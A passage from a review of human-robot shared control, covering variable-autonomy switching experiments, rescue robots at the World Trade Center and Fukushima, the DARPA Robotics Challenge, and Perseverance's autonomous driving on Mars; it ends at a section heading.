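Chiou and colleagues then used a real robot on one floor of a university building, and this time collected the human-initiative data in the same experiment. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, drove the robot once in each of three modes, in rotated order. In each of three search areas, they had to identify a hazard sign and a stuffed toy, either a meerkat representing a living victim or a teddy bear representing a dead one. After each area, they marked what they had found and the robot's route on a paper floor plan. A box that wasn't on the map narrowed the way into one office, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and the Wi-Fi was weak in one of the offices.

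| | Teleoperation | Human-initiative | Mixed-initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (s) | 366.3 | 327.9 | 349.5 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Mode switches per run | – | 9.1 | 15.1 |

Human initiative was significantly faster than teleoperation. Mixed initiative fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. Twelve people are too few to rule out a real difference between human and mixed initiative, but the large advantage seen in the simulation did not reappear.

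### Fights over the controls

The mixed mode had six more switches per run than the human-initiative mode. The switcher itself made 3.4 switches per run. If operators had reversed all of them, the total would have risen by 6.8, which is close to the actual increase.

Chiou and colleagues call this back-and-forth "conflict for control". It arose when an operator sensibly departed from the expert's route. For example, some operators left the centre of an office to read a hazard sign up close. The expert's route still led to the centre, so the error grew and the switcher changed to autonomy. The operator, who hadn't finished reading, took the controls back, and the error could start growing again. Operators struggling to get past the unmapped box had the same trouble, because the expert's route didn't account for the box.

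The switcher measured the lack of progress correctly but wrongly treated it as a sure sign that the operator needed help. A robot makes no progress towards its goal while its operator is drawing on a floor plan or inspecting a sign, but only the operator who is drawing needs help. The rule about reversing separates out only one such case. The problem had not appeared on the simulated course because operators there had little reason to leave the route.

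Warnings did not prevent the fights. The switcher announced each change with an alarm like an aircraft's engine-failure warning, a spoken message and a notice on the screen. This is explicit coordination on Jiang and Arkin's scale, but the operator could not refuse a change before it happened, as management by consent or by exception would have allowed. The switcher also paused for a couple of seconds after each change, but that was too short for an operator to finish a manoeuvre.

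Runs took longer when the switcher acted more often. Conflicts over control may have slowed people down, or the switcher may have acted more for people who were already slow. Many operators said they generally trusted the switcher but felt restricted and found it intrusive at times. Others thought it was redundant because they could easily press the button themselves.

### Equal practice

*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2023, first presented in 2019) reports an experiment in which 20 people each drove a simulated course five times. Ten used human initiative throughout and ten used mixed initiative, so both groups had the same amount of practice. The average time fell from 291 to 280 seconds with human initiative and from 292 to 282 seconds with mixed initiative. Given the spread of times on the last run, a true difference between the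 groups of more than about seven seconds is unlikely. Workload averaged 31 with human initiative and 38 with mixed initiative, but the difference was not significant.

Both groups were still improving after more than an hour, judging by an experienced experimenter's time of only about 272 seconds in either mode. So the system's initiative seems to add nothing for a trained operator on a simple navigation task. But the experiment favored human initiative, because participants knew that the sensor noise and the picture task were coming, if not exactly when, and could always reach the button.

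### Two hundred searchers

Mixed initiative did better where no operator could attend to everything. In *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control* (Hardin and Goodrich, 2009), each participant had 200 simulated robots and ten minutes to find five people lost in the wilderness. The robots also found objects, and the participant had to decide which ones came from a missing person's backpack.

With human initiative, which the paper calls adjustable autonomy, the participant drew search areas and assigned robots to them. A robot that finished its area usually waited for orders. With robot initiative, or adaptive autonomy, the robots chose their own areas and the participant only classified objects. Whenever the participant confirmed a backpack item, some robots began a closer search around it. With mixed initiative, the participant could assign robots, and those that finished an area chose the next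 one themselves.

In the first experiment, with 12 participants, the number of missing people found did not differ significantly between the modes. For the second, with 18 participants, Hardin and Goodrich slowed the robots and halved their chance of detecting an object, so that where the robots looked mattered more.

| Second experiment | Human-initiative | Robot-initiative | Mixed-initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
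| Ground covered | under 55% | almost 90% | 63% |
| Time robots stood idle | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Simulator steps to classify an object | 923 | 163 | 550 |

Mixed initiative had the highest probability of success, at about 57%, followed by human initiative and then robot initiative. This measure combines the chance that a missing person is in a searched area with the chance that the robots detect them there. But mixed and human initiative tied for the number of people found, the most important result, with robot initiative behind them.

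The robots covered a lot of ground on their own but chose poor places to look. Participants chose better places, but left robots idle because they were busy or hadn't noticed that a search had finished. Under mixed initiative, the robots searched on their own during that idle time.

Participants overrode robots, often sending some across the map when others were nearer. With 200 robots, the rest kept searching. The Birmingham building had only one robot, so every override interrupted the whole job. Jiang and Arkin class the search system as reactive and uncoordinated, which makes it cruder than the Birmingham switcher. The search system probably worked because the person and the software seldom tried to direct the same robot at once. Hardin and Goodrich name three requirements: the person and the robots must be good at different things, the robots must be able to make progress without waiting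 for orders, and the person must be able to direct many of them quickly.

### Sensing what the operator is doing

The Birmingham group tried to reduce conflicts over control by giving the switcher information about the operator. *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control* (Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues, 2021) used a webcam to estimate which way the operator's head was turned. If the operator was looking away from the control screen, the robot stayed in autonomy or switched to it. The original switcher could hand control to an operator who was looking at another screen, as happened when sensor noise slowed the robot during the picture task. The new version showed slightly lower workload and fewer switches, but with eight participants none of the differences was significant.

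*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) added to the earlier switcher an estimate of where the operator was heading, based on the robot's angle and distance to each possible goal. The new switcher first applies rules about the operator's attention, then a rule that leaves an exploring operator in control. It uses the speed error only when none of these rules applies. Thirteen people tried both switchers in a simulated disaster site with objects to inspect.

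| | Old switcher | New switcher |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts noted by experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Conflicts reported by operators | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Collisions | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Mode switches | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| Time to finish (s) | 283 | 272 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 43.7 | 40.0 |

Conflicts roughly halved, and ten people had no collisions, compared with five before. (The paper calls the difference in collisions significant but prints a p-value of 0.23; its test statistic corresponds to 0.023.) Time and workload did not change significantly. Operators still had about four conflicts in a run of less than five minutes. The study shows that sensing can undo much of the harm the old switcher did, but it had no human-initiative condition, so it can't show whether the new switcher works better than letting only the operator switch.

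Panagopoulos and colleagues mention two other designs that require agreement. In one, control changes hands only if the other side consents. In the other, the person and the robot negotiate and make concessions over time. A consent rule should prevent most conflicts over control, but an operator who is overwhelmed or has lost the radio link can't consent, and that operator most needs a system that acts by itself.

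Some recent work changes the robot's plan instead of switching who drives. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction*, treat a departure from the route as a clue to where the operator wants to go. Their software projects a cone ahead of the robot in the direction the operator seems to intend, picks a point on its far edge, and plans a new route through that point to the final goal. If the guess is right, the operator can let go of the joystick. In a test, ten people guided a small robot to three markers in a room. Hands-on time fell from 130 seconds under direct control to 52 with the system. Total time fell from 132 to 102 seconds, but this difference was not statistically significant. Everybody did the direct-control runs first, so practice may again account for some of the gain. The method works poorly when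 operators suddenly change their minds, back up, or take a quick look at something before committing to a direction. In the Birmingham building, the conflicts over control also arose when operators went for a closer look.

Software that blends commands can also vary the robot's share with its confidence about what the operator wants. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps the robot's share at 80%, so that the person always keeps some influence. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) instead gives the robot full autonomy once the system is confident which object the operator wants. The system infers this from the operator's gaze and the robot's motion, and measures its uncertainty as entropy. Four equally likely objects give an entropy of 2 bits, while a 97% belief in one object and 1% in each of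 the others gives about 0.24 bits. Low entropy means high confidence, but the system could still have the wrong object. A cap gives the operator only limited protection against such a mistake. If the operator turns left at 20 degrees per second and the robot turns right at the same rate, an 80% share for the robot still produces a right turn of 12 degrees per second, until its confidence drops.

The system in *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reads the operator's face, heart signals and arm movements, and takes over one of two robot arms after a full second of apparent frustration, fatigue, stress or sadness. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, did tabletop tasks with no help, with help triggered by geometry, or with help triggered by their emotional state. Reviewing recordings of themselves, they labelled 57%, 71% and 79% of the marked moments as productive,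 respectively. The paper reports a gain of up to 39.7% over no help, but the gain over the geometric trigger was 11%. The system's estimate of a person's state matched the person's own label only 26% of the time, although the trigger only has to distinguish bad states from the rest. Operators absorbed in the camera picture also overlooked the on-screen notices, which led to minor conflicts when the help started.

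### When the system's initiative is worth having

Whether to let the system take control depends on how often the person fails to switch when they should, and how often the system switches when it shouldn't. In the Birmingham building experiment, the mixed mode took 21.6 seconds longer than human initiative and had 3.4 system switches per run, a net loss of about six seconds per switch. A robot that stands still for 40 seconds, about as long as a set of cards took in the simulation, loses about as much time as six of those switches. A system that prevented one such standstill for every six unwanted switches would therefore roughly break even. The 21.6-second difference was not statistically significant, so this estimate gives an order of magnitude at best.

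A trained operator with one robot, a reliable link and a button within reach will rarely leave the robot standing for that long. For that operator, human initiative is simpler and, on the present evidence, about as good. The system's initiative becomes more valuable when the operator has many robots, has to look away for long periods or may lose the link. Chiou and colleagues argue that it would help when the link is lost or the operator is incapacitated, but they did not test either case. Their argument is still strong, because without the system's initiative a teleoperated robot would stop, and an absent operator can't compete with the system for control.

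A lack of commands from the operator may therefore be a better trigger for a takeover than a lack of progress. The system would take control when the operator stopped steering, and would otherwise intervene only to prevent a collision. It would return control only to someone who was looking at the screen. This rule would miss an operator who was actively searching the same room twice, but the speed error can't reliably distinguish that operator from one who has found something worth a closer look.

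## What has human involvement done for rescue robots in the field?

In the Birmingham experiments, people and software competed to drive a robot around a university building. At real disaster sites, people have usually done all the driving, even when software that could have helped them already existed. Researchers have studied these sites through observation, because they can't repeat a rescue to compare two ways of controlling a robot. Competitions come somewhat closer to such a comparison, but the teams use different robots and operators.

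### The World Trade Center, 2001

The first known search of a collapsed building by robots followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Murphy (2004), in *Trial by Fire*, describes the work of four robot teams, one of which she led. Over ten days, rescuers called the robots out eight times, used them four times and searched eight voids in the rubble. Most voids were less than a metre wide, and many were still hot. Rescuers could see about two metres in with a camera on a pole, while the robots went 5 to 20 metres. The robots found several sets of human remains but no survivors.

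People teleoperated every robot. The shoebox-sized model that did most of the work had no interface for computer control. Researchers had written software that let an older robot detect when it had flipped over and right itself, and other software that alerted the operator to skin colour, heat and movement, but neither ran on the newer robots at the site. Rescue workers also distrusted full autonomy. The operation therefore provides evidence about how teleoperation performed, but not about whether more autonomy would have helped.

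Murphy's group later analysed the video from the robots' cameras. An average search lasted 6 minutes 44 seconds. The smaller robots' operators spent about 10% of their time adjusting the headlights, even though the camera's automatic brightness correction cancelled out the change. They knew this, but said they were trying anything to get a better view. The robot was stuck on top of rubble or in the wrong shape for the terrain for 9% of an average search, and something blocked the camera for 18% of the time. Some of these periods may overlap.

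The operators' most serious error was missing human remains. One picture from inside a hollow steel beam showed a torso, a head and a hand. Searchers at the site identified only the torso, though many of them watched the video repeatedly. Firefighters in Florida noticed the head and hand when they reviewed the tape later. Murphy concludes that unaided human perception may not be good enough for this work, especially when people are tired. Nobody can calculate how often operators missed remains, because nobody knows how many the robots passed.

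### Two people for one robot

Each robot needed a second person to handle its cable or safety rope. This person pulled the cable an average of 7.75 times per search to keep it from tangling, and another 9.25 times to help the robot climb or go deeper into the rubble. That is about five actions every two minutes. A few careful pulls on the rope also righted a robot that had flipped over.

The only wireless robot on the rubble pile lost its link on the way back, perhaps ten metres from the entrance. The link had cut in and out for 1 minute 40 seconds before failing completely. Rescuers tried to pull the robot out, but the rope broke and they never recovered it. It might have escaped if it could have retraced its route, but that would have required a new way to track its position, because the rough ground made its distance readings useless.

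The second person also helped with the search. *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* (2016), a retrospective from the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), describes exercises in buildings due for demolition, where operators who drove and searched at the same time could drive past a victim in front of the robot. Steering through rubble from a camera a few centimetres above the ground took too much of their attention. CRASAR compares the second person to a passenger who looks for the address while somebody else drives. According to the retrospective, researchers before 2001 had assumed that one person could easily run one robot, and that the real challenge was having one person run several.

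The retrospective also repeats a slogan from Jenny Burke's doctoral thesis, that "2 heads are 9 times better than 1". A field study of 28 robot operators gives more modest support. Burke, Murphy and colleagues report in *Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction* that operators who talked more with their teammates about the task had better situation awareness and found the victim more often. They suggest that talking helps the pair build a shared picture of the robot and the space around it. The causation could also run the other way, since an operator who understands the scene has more to talk about. Extra viewers alone were not enough at the World Trade Center, where many people looked at the same picture and missed the remains in it.

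Teleoperation has also lasted, according to the 2016 retrospective, because responders are short of time and every disaster holds surprises, so they want to see what the robot sees and change the plan at once. They can't do this with a robot that leaves with a task and reports back later. CRASAR calls teleoperation the preferred mode for almost every response task, including those for drones and boats. This judgement draws on long experience, as robots had by then worked at 49 more disasters in 17 countries, but it also reflects the autonomy available at the time.

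### Fukushima, 2011

After a tsunami caused three meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, robots inspected the buildings and measured radiation. Chiou and colleagues recount that plant workers had to drive the robots after only brief training. They often worked for hours in protective suits, with radiation alarms sounding. Some robots had autonomous functions, but the workers used pure teleoperation because the industry did not trust those functions.

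The robots let people inspect places that were too radioactive to enter, which was a large benefit even when the driving was clumsy. But teleoperation was hard for people who were new to it and already under stress. A plant worker with a few hours' practice lacks the experience that helps an operator partly make up for a poor interface. The workers still had reason to leave the autonomous functions off, because nobody had tested them in those buildings and a robot stuck in a corridor could have blocked the next one.

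At the German chemical plant in 2024, the team left autonomy unused for a different reason. Its driver-assistance equipment was unsuited to the site. Better driving software would not have solved that problem or the lack of trust at Fukushima.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge, 2015

Fukushima led DARPA, the US military's research agency, to organise a competition for robots that could work in a damaged plant built for people. At the finals in California in June 2015, 23 teams had an hour per run to complete eight tasks. The robot had to:

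- drive a vehicle
- get out of it
- open a door and go through
- turn a valve
- cut a hole in a wall with a power tool
- do a surprise task, which was a lever on the first day and a plug on the second
- cross rubble
- climb stairs

Only three teams completed all eight tasks at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, according to The Robot Report. Discover's *The Most Epic Robot Fails of the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that the winner, KAIST of South Korea, took less than 45 minutes. A team lost ten minutes when its robot fell, if the robot could continue at all.

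The organisers deliberately degraded the main link between operators and robots during much of the course. Another link always worked, but it carried only 9,600 bits per second. At that rate, a 50-kilobyte camera picture takes about 42 seconds to arrive, while the angles of 30 joints, at 16 bits each, take 0.05 seconds. Operators could therefore know the robot's posture almost continuously while their view of its surroundings was badly out of date.

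Several teams used this difference. Boston Engineering (2022), which DARPA chose to lead an independent study of the teams, reports that their screens showed two drawings of the robot in a three-dimensional scan of its surroundings. One showed where the robot had stood when the last scan or picture arrived, and the other showed its current position, calculated from the joint angles. The operator could see how far the robot had moved since the picture was taken and keep working. The team from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida turned the valve this way with very few new pictures. The method fails if the calculated position is wrong, as when some robots went through the motions of gripping the valve while the hand was beside it.

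### Who did what

For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked the teams how much autonomy they had used and what had gone wrong. They found that no robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous, even for a single task. In most teams, the operator pointed out the valve or drill in the picture, often by laying a virtual model over it. The robot then refined the position, planned its arm movement and kept its balance. If all went well, the operator typically only had to point out objects.

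On the rubble course of tilted concrete blocks, the robot often proposed a series of footsteps and the operator adjusted them one by one. Of the roles described earlier, this was closest to setting fine-grained waypoints, while in the valve task the operator acted more like a supervisor. Operators wanted to be able to switch quickly between such levels of control, from choosing a whole task to moving a single joint.

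At the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals, greater autonomy was not associated with higher scores. Boston Engineering's evaluators observed 20 of the 23 teams and found that the best ones used very different amounts of autonomy. Letting the operator preview a movement in simulation before the robot carried it out was the only interface technique they compared that made a statistically significant difference. Well-trained teams that did this were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that did not. Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, also link better performance to a good balance between the operator's and the robot's abilities, and to displays that combine several sensors in one view.

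These are correlations among teams that differed in many other ways, most obviously in their robots' bodies. Some robots could stay upright easily on wheels, tracks or several limbs, while others had to balance constantly on two legs.

| | Stable robots | Balancing robots |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the door task | 100% | 80% |
| Time on the valve, compared with the average team | 50% | 122% |
| Falls per attempt when moving | 2.4% | 10.3% |
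| Falls per attempt when handling objects | 0% | 6.7% |

Stable robots took four of the top five places. Their operators didn't have to worry about a fall, so they could steer with simple directions and think about the task. KAIST's robot knelt on its wheels to go through the door, which made it shorter and stopped its hips swinging towards the frame. But two stable robots scored nothing, and one two-legged robot earned all eight points.

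The evaluators also built a formula to predict the teams' scores from their training and interaction methods. Its predictions were within one point 71% of the time, compared with 45% for the teams' own predictions and 31% for random guesses. This is some evidence that the interaction between person and robot decides the result, but the formula's success partly reflects the hardware, because the evaluators counted the robot's stability as part of its "technique".

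### Operator errors and robot errors

Atkeson and colleagues found that all of the top six teams had made major operator errors, each leading to a fall, a long delay, a reset or a failed task. They call operator error the biggest enemy of performance at the finals. They also credit the operators with the robots' successes, and think that improving the way people and robots work together would be the cheapest way to make the robots better. The robots, their software and the radio link failed too:

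| What happened | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|
| IHMC's robot fell on the stairs on the first day | A software bug that extensive testing had missed was partly to blame |
| The robot of a Japanese team, AIST-NEDO, fell as it left the rubble | It misjudged the height of the ground by 4 cm |
| KAIST had trouble with the drill | The bit was slightly longer than the one in practice |
| The forearms of an Atlas, a two-legged robot that several teams used, shut down | The motors overheated |
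| A Carnegie Mellon robot called CHIMP crashed the car | The link failed and the robot had no instruction to stop by itself |
| IHMC's robot lurched during a victory walk after its second run | Its operators started the walk although falls had damaged its hip |

In the last case, Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* adds that the crowd shouted a warning, but the operators were in a garage and couldn't hear it. A person standing by the robot would have known to stop.

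CHIMP crashed because its link failed and its designers had left it unable to act without one. Atkeson and colleagues say that it could easily have stopped by itself or even driven the whole course. Their own team, a partnership between Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) and Carnegie Mellon, lost its link for at least six minutes in front of the stairs and had to wait. They regret not programming their robot to begin something useful on its own.

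The finding about the top six teams rests on voluntary reports from competitors, and it is not a rate. Even a very careful operator will probably slip once if the job takes enough commands. Suppose a run takes 200 commands and the operator gets each one right 99.5% of the time. The chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With 100 commands, the chance of making no errors falls to 39%. Handing routine steps to the robot therefore reduces operator errors even without a more skilful operator, as long as the robot does those steps reliably. Placing footsteps one at a time probably slowed teams for this reason. Teams that crossed the concrete blocks took 7 minutes 40 seconds on average, compared with 4 minutes 47 seconds for those that pushed through loose debris using waypoints or simple directions, though the two courses also differed in difficulty.

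Time pressure seems to have made matters worse. CHIMP's operators aimed for a fast time, while the WPI-CMU operators aimed only for points and finished their first run about 30 seconds before the hour was up. CHIMP fell, although it was designed so that falling wouldn't be a concern, while the WPI-CMU team's two-legged Atlas stayed up on both days. The hurry affected the operators, but Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot fell because it moved too fast.

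### Stopping in time for a person to help

The WPI-CMU Atlas was the only robot of its kind that didn't fall. In *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues attribute this to software that detected a coming failure and stopped the robot in time for a remote supervisor to step in.

The software tracked the capture point, the spot on the ground where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. The team corrected this point for outside forces, such as the push of a wall against the robot's hand. If the corrected point moved too close to the edge of the area under the feet, the robot froze. A simpler measure, the position of the robot's centre of mass, usually gave a warning too late because it does not account for how fast the robot is tipping.

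During the drilling task, the robot began to push itself over. The software froze it, and the operator manually moved it back to a safe posture. At the rehearsal, the padded cage around its head caught on a door frame as the robot stepped sideways. The software detected the sideways force and kept both feet on the ground. Cameras at the robot's knees also let the operator compare each real footstep with the planned one.

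Freezing works because a robot with both feet on the floor can often hold its position while a person decides what to do. It's less useful mid-stride. An MIT team had its robot automatically take a rapid step when it detected an impending fall, which no operator could have ordered in time over a poor link. Designers can therefore divide emergencies by how long the robot can safely wait, and leave to a person only those that allow enough time to respond.

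The finals were still far easier than a disaster. Teams knew most of the tasks beforehand, often down to the dimensions of the objects, and their operators had practised for months. Many robots also needed someone to physically rescue them. Atkeson and colleagues think that, among the teams that tried every task, only CHIMP and their own robot would have lasted both days without such help. They also think no robot there could have coped with Fukushima.

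### Several robots and no contact

A person running several robots can't attend to all of them at once, even when the radio works. Search simulations allow more controlled study of this problem because the same person can run the same robots in different ways. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, cite a simulated search and rescue experiment by Wang and colleagues in which people either controlled each robot by hand or directed robots that coordinated with one another. The results strongly favoured coordination.

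In one related experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving sums. When the robot got stuck, they took significantly longer to notice if it had been following waypoints than if they had been driving it by hand, because their attention had shifted to the sums. Adding a beep and a flashing icon removed the difference. This controlled experiment suggests that a rescue robot with more autonomy also needs a better way to alert its operator.

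In another experiment, Goodrich and colleagues had 11 people each direct three robots that had to catch three opponents. At random moments, Tetris replaced the robots on the screen, so the person could neither see nor command them, much as if a radio link had been lost. The researchers compared five sets of robot behaviours and measured how often at least one robot was close to an opponent. Teleoperation did worst. The two best sets were the only ones in which a robot without orders began to wander and search on its own instead of standing still until somebody gave it a command.

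The sets differed in other ways, and staying close to an opponent did not always lead to a catch, which required two robots. But the result agrees with what happened to CHIMP and to the robot lost at the World Trade Center. When a robot loses its operator, much of the harm comes from the robot having nothing sensible to do next.

People also changed how they worked when they had too much to do. With three robots to steer in a difficult maze, 23 participants did better than the researchers' model predicted. They had stopped sending each robot to its own goal and instead spread the robots out, used whichever was nearest to a new goal, and ignored goals far from all of them. No designer had planned this strategy, and an interface that forced people to serve the robots in turn would have prevented it.

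DARPA made loss of contact a central part of its Subterranean Challenge. The final took place in a former limestone mine in Louisville, Kentucky, in September 2021. Each team sent in a group of walking, driving or flying robots to find objects such as backpacks and dummy survivors and report their positions. Only one person per team could supervise the robots, and rock blocked much of the radio signal. The robots therefore had to explore out of contact, then come back into range or pass their findings along a chain of radio relays. The supervisor could send robots to neglected areas and check possible finds before reporting them. This job was very different from driving a shoebox-sized robot while a colleague held its cable. No team ran the same course both with and without its supervisor, so the number of points the supervisor added is unknown.

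### From the competition to 2026

DARPA's more recent Triage Challenge covers the step after robots find people. Drones and ground robots look for signs such as heavy bleeding or trouble breathing and pass this information to medics, so medics can decide whom to reach first. This reverses the advisor's role from the earlier list.

Robots can now do some of the 2015 challenge tasks without an operator. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) follows IHMC's work from the teleoperation and scripted movements of the challenge to a humanoid called Alex, which repeatedly opens doors and walks through them fully automatically. Alex has done this with a real door as well as those built for testing. Much of the human work now happens before the run, when an engineer assembles the behaviour from smaller actions, previews it on the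 screen and adds fallbacks for steps that fail. This suits types of door the engineer knows, but a door in a burned building may be warped or have rubble behind it, and somebody would then have to change the behaviour on the spot.

IJtsma and Hargis (2026), in *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*, argue that more capable robots increase the need for coordination with people. Somebody still has to follow what the robot is doing, redirect it, work out why it failed and pass its findings to the rest of the rescue team. They treat this coordination as work in its own right and have built software that maps when it arises during a mission. They demonstrate the software on a disaster case as a way to compare designs before building a robot, and don't claim that it predicts how a crew will perform. It could, for instance, show a designer that two robots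 are likely to need the same person at the same time. The searchers in 2001 handled a simpler version of that problem by assigning two people to each robot.

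## How does distance change the person's part in space robotics?

The farther away a robot is, the longer its signals take to arrive and the less a person can do once it has started to move. Rescue operators usually see their robot's camera images within a second. An astronaut in orbit can steer a robot on the ground below almost directly. An operator on Earth can drive a robot on the Moon by moving it a little and waiting for the picture, or by giving it short tasks and watching the results. Pictures from Mars are old by the time they reach Earth, so operators send the robot a plan in advance and learn the results later.

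### One slipping wheel

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) operates Perseverance, a car-sized rover that landed on Mars in February 2021. JPL's *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel* gives its possible top speed as 120 metres per hour. Suppose a rover is moving at that speed when one wheel begins to slip in soft sand. The rover's picture of the slip has to reach the operator, who takes two seconds to notice the problem and press stop, and then the command has to travel back to the rover.

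| Signal delay each way | Time until the wheel stops | How far the wheel rolls meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4 seconds | 13 cm |
| 3 seconds | 8 seconds | 27 cm |
| 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 80 m |

A signal takes about 0.8 seconds to travel from the space station to the ground and back by relay satellite, compared with 2.6 seconds from Earth to the Moon and back. The one-second and three-second rows therefore slightly overstate the signal delay in those two cases, but video often lags behind the signal. In tests from the station, Seidel, Schmidt and colleagues found that the picture took up to two seconds longer to settle after a movement (*Toward Space Exploration on Legs*).

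A few centimetres of wheel spin are usually harmless, but 80 metres could bury the wheel, and stopping it doesn't free it. If the operator needs three attempts, thinks for ten seconds before each and waits to see each result, the job takes 36 seconds with a one-second delay each way, 48 seconds with a three-second delay and two hours with a 20-minute delay. On Mars it would take longer, because the team normally plans a whole Martian day, or sol, at once instead of sending one command at a time.

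The rover must therefore handle anything urgent itself. According to Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*, Perseverance checks its tilt against a limit eight times a second. Even at top speed, it moves only about four millimetres between checks.

Delay also restricts the kind of work people attempt. According to *A Methodology to Assess the Human Factors Associated with Lunar Teleoperated Assembly* (2020), operators have mostly used robots on other worlds for scouting and geology because of the delay, but a crew stationed near the Moon could try more intricate work such as assembly. Astronauts on the space station tested short-delay control with a rover in 2013. *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (2017) reports that each astronaut maintained all three parts of situation awareness more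 than 67% of the time, so at least one part could be missing for up to a third of the time. The paper attributes much of the astronauts' awareness to an interactive 3D display of what the robot was doing.

### A driving day on Mars

People choose where Perseverance should go. JPL's rover planners, who act as its drivers, then draw waypoints on images taken from orbit. The waypoints are usually no more than 100 metres apart, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The planners also mark zones the rover must stay inside and zones it must avoid. The team runs the plan through a simulation, sends it to Mars and waits.

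The rover steers itself between waypoints with software called AutoNav. It photographs the ground as it rolls, builds a 3D map and picks a path around hazards. Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously* gives AutoNav's range as about 15 metres ahead.

Before each short move, nominally about a metre, AutoNav draws a box around all the places where each wheel might end up. The size of the box depends on the slip predicted for the rover's tilt. AutoNav then checks how far a wheel could drop within its box and whether the rover's belly would clear the ground. Higher predicted slip makes the boxes larger and so more likely to contain a rock. Overestimating slip can therefore stop the rover on safe ground.

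Other limits apply once the rover is moving. In autumn 2024, when Verma and colleagues wrote, the main reasons for stopping were:

| What the rover checks | When it stops |
|---|---|
| The path ahead | It finds no safe way to continue, which includes any path with a predicted tilt above 24° |
| Actual tilt | Above 25° |
| Slip | Above 60%, meaning that it advances less than 40 cm for every metre its wheels turn |
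| Motor current | Too high for too long, often because a wheel is pushing against a rock |
| Time | The time set aside for driving has run out |

An AutoNav drive normally ends when time runs out, since that means the rover went as far as it could.

Another problem is that the rover's estimate of its position becomes less certain over a long drive. To be safe, the rover enlarges the forbidden zones on its map by the amount of this uncertainty. If planners leave a corridor ten metres wide between two forbidden zones, an uncertainty of three metres narrows it to four, and one of five metres closes it. Verma and colleagues describe software that reduces the uncertainty to one or two metres by comparing the rover's own panorama with an orbital map. Mark Maimone explains in JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) that by October 2026 the rover's newest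 software could do this mid-drive.

### How much of the driving is autonomous?

Perseverance broke the record for distance driven on another world on 11 October 2026, when its total reached 45.22 kilometres. Its longest drive in one Martian day was 412 metres. JPL reports that the rover has used AutoNav to evaluate the ground for more than 90% of its distance, compared with about 5% for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

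"Evaluate" matters here, because the rover can map the ground without acting on the map. Verma and colleagues give a fuller breakdown for the first 30 kilometres or so, up to September 2024:

| What the rover did | Share of distance |
|---|---|
| Mapped the ground and steered around hazards | 75% |
| Mapped the ground and would have stopped before a hazard | 1% |
| Mapped the ground but didn't use the map to judge its path | 15% |
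| Tracked its position from pictures without mapping | 8% |
| Drove without using pictures | 1% |

The "over 90%" figure combines the three kinds of driving with mapping. In 75% of the driving, the rover could choose its own way around a rock. Obstacle avoidance did not slow it down: it drove at about 92 metres per hour with obstacle avoidance and 83 in the modes that ignore the map. Self-driving substantially slowed Curiosity, which has an earlier version of AutoNav, to about 20 metres per hour.

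### When the software can't find a way

In March 2024, Perseverance entered ground so rough that AutoNav repeatedly stopped because it could find no safe path. For two months, rover planners drew the routes by hand, and the rover drove only as far each sol as they could see clearly in the pictures. These 35 drives averaged 43 metres per sol, while the 143 drives with AutoNav averaged 130.

People took over where the ground was worst, so the averages don't show that they are worse drivers. On that stretch, the alternative to 43 metres was often a rover that didn't move at all. This is the clearest case on Mars of people continuing a drive that the software couldn't, though they also had freedoms that AutoNav lacked. They looked for a different route and found an earlier way down into a flat river valley, where the rover could drive itself again.

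The team also raised the maximum tilt AutoNav could allow when planning paths from 16 to 20 degrees. They reduced the clearance required under the rover's belly from 25 to 20 centimetres after confirming that the rover didn't need the extra five. When it later had to climb a steeper slope, they ran thousands of simulated drives before raising the tilt limit again, to 24 degrees. AutoNav then no longer failed to find paths, but over one two-week period a separate slip check ended four of the next five drives early because the wheels were slipping too much in loose sand.

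Some repairs took longer. In August 2023, the steering motors began to stall against mostly buried rocks. Several stalls made the brakes close while the motor was still turning, which can damage both. Engineers allow each motor five such events in its lifetime, and one motor had three within 156 sols. They halted driving, traced the fault to brakes that shared a control channel, changed nine settings and resumed driving two weeks after the last event.

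Operators on Earth could not have reacted in time to stop a stall as it began, but they could prevent a sixth or seventh because the rover stopped by itself and stayed safe while they worked out what was wrong. A 20-minute signal delay matters little to a repair that takes two weeks, so distance mainly rules out rescues that have to happen quickly.

### What to study, and when

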